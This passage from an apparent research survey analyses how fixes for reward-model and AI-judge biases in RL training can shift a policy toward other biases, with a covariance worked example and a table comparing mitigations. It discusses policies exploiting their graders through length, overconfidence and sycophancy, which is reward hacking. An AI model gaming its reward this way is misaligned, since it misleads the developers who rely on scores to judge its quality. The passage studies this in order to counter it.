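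*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) combined a training curriculum with pairwise rewards. This lowered the policy's repetition score from 11.5 before any training to 7.5, whereas ordinary rubric training raised it to 13.6. Repetition clearly improved, but it is only one symptom, and the length penalty also improved the one symptom it targeted.

### Why a fixed test set can't show that a bias is gone

Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for cases where correcting one bias pushes a policy towards another. They prove that no score on a fixed set of answers (an "audit set") can distinguish this from a real improvement.

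Scores on an audit set depend only on the judge and the answers in the set. The result of training also depends on the starting policy, because the features of its answers tend to occur together. Suppose the judge adds a bonus for each of several features, and these features are normally distributed in the starting policy's answers. At the optimum, training changes the average level of a feature by:

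> shift = sum of (covariance with each feature × bonus for that feature) ÷ β

Suppose a judge gives one point for each standard deviation of length and one for each standard deviation of assurance, with β = 1. Length and assurance are uncorrelated in policy A's answers. Policy B hedges more in its longer answers, so the correlation there is −0.5. The table shows how far training moves each policy, in standard deviations, before and after developers remove the bonus for length.

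| Policy | Length, before | Assurance, before | Length, after | Assurance, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| B | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1 |

The correction leaves policy A's assurance unchanged but doubles the shift in policy B's. Both cases use the same judge and correction, so every score on the audit set is identical.

The full proof constructs four starting policies. The correction works cleanly for one. For another, answers improve but a second bias grows. For the other two, answers don't improve, either because the pressure has moved to another bias or because the correction removed something useful. Adding more test answers doesn't help, and neither does knowing the true quality of every answer in the set.

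To distinguish these outcomes, developers have to optimize one policy against the original judge and another against the corrected judge, then measure the change in the answers' true quality and in every other feature that might sway the judge. If quality rises and the other features don't change, the correction has worked. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with a second, unrelated starting policy.

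This can only rule out biases that someone thought to measure. It also requires a measure of true quality, and a reference judge used as that measure might share the bias.

None of the 30 published mitigations in the survey came with all of this evidence. For five of them, quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the drop appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested the method. For another 12, the papers reported better policies but did not measure enough other features. For the remaining 13, the papers did not isolate the mitigation's effect on a policy's quality. Many of these methods may still work despite the missing evidence. The Rubric Dropout and RubricArmor papers also fall short of this standard, because neither reports how the policies' confidence or sycophancy changed.

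The table compares the main mitigations. "Indirect" means that the content of the answers could change.

| Mitigation | What it blocks | What remains | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral rewriting | Most of the average effect of style in one model | Traces of style, reversed gaps in another model, some changed facts | Weak for training: facts mostly fixed, but tested on complaints without training a policy |
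| Better prompts and both orders | Order effects and some disagreement with people | Biases that people share | Moderate for evaluation, untested in training |
| Judge panels | Errors that only one judge makes | Shared errors | Moderate, indirect: best-of-n selection with older reward models |
| Retrained judges | Faults that the new training examples cover | Other biases, possible loss of accuracy | Moderate, indirect: large gains, but an AI judge measured them |
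| Correcting scores for length | The overall link between length and score | Length bias among answers to one prompt | Mixed, indirect: results depend on the method and reward model |
| Rubric Dropout | Some reliance on single criteria | Most of the late decline, and probably leniency across all criteria | Moderate in science, weak in medicine, indirect: mostly single runs |
| RubricArmor | Missing and vague criteria | The judge's own biases, flaws its agents miss | Moderate for better rubrics, weak against hacking, indirect: about 47 updates |
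| Length penalty | Long answers | Overconfidence and more wrong answers | Fairly strong evidence of harm, indirect: 12 runs with one policy |
| Stronger KL penalty | Most exploitation of the grader | Little of the benefit of training | Limited, indirect |
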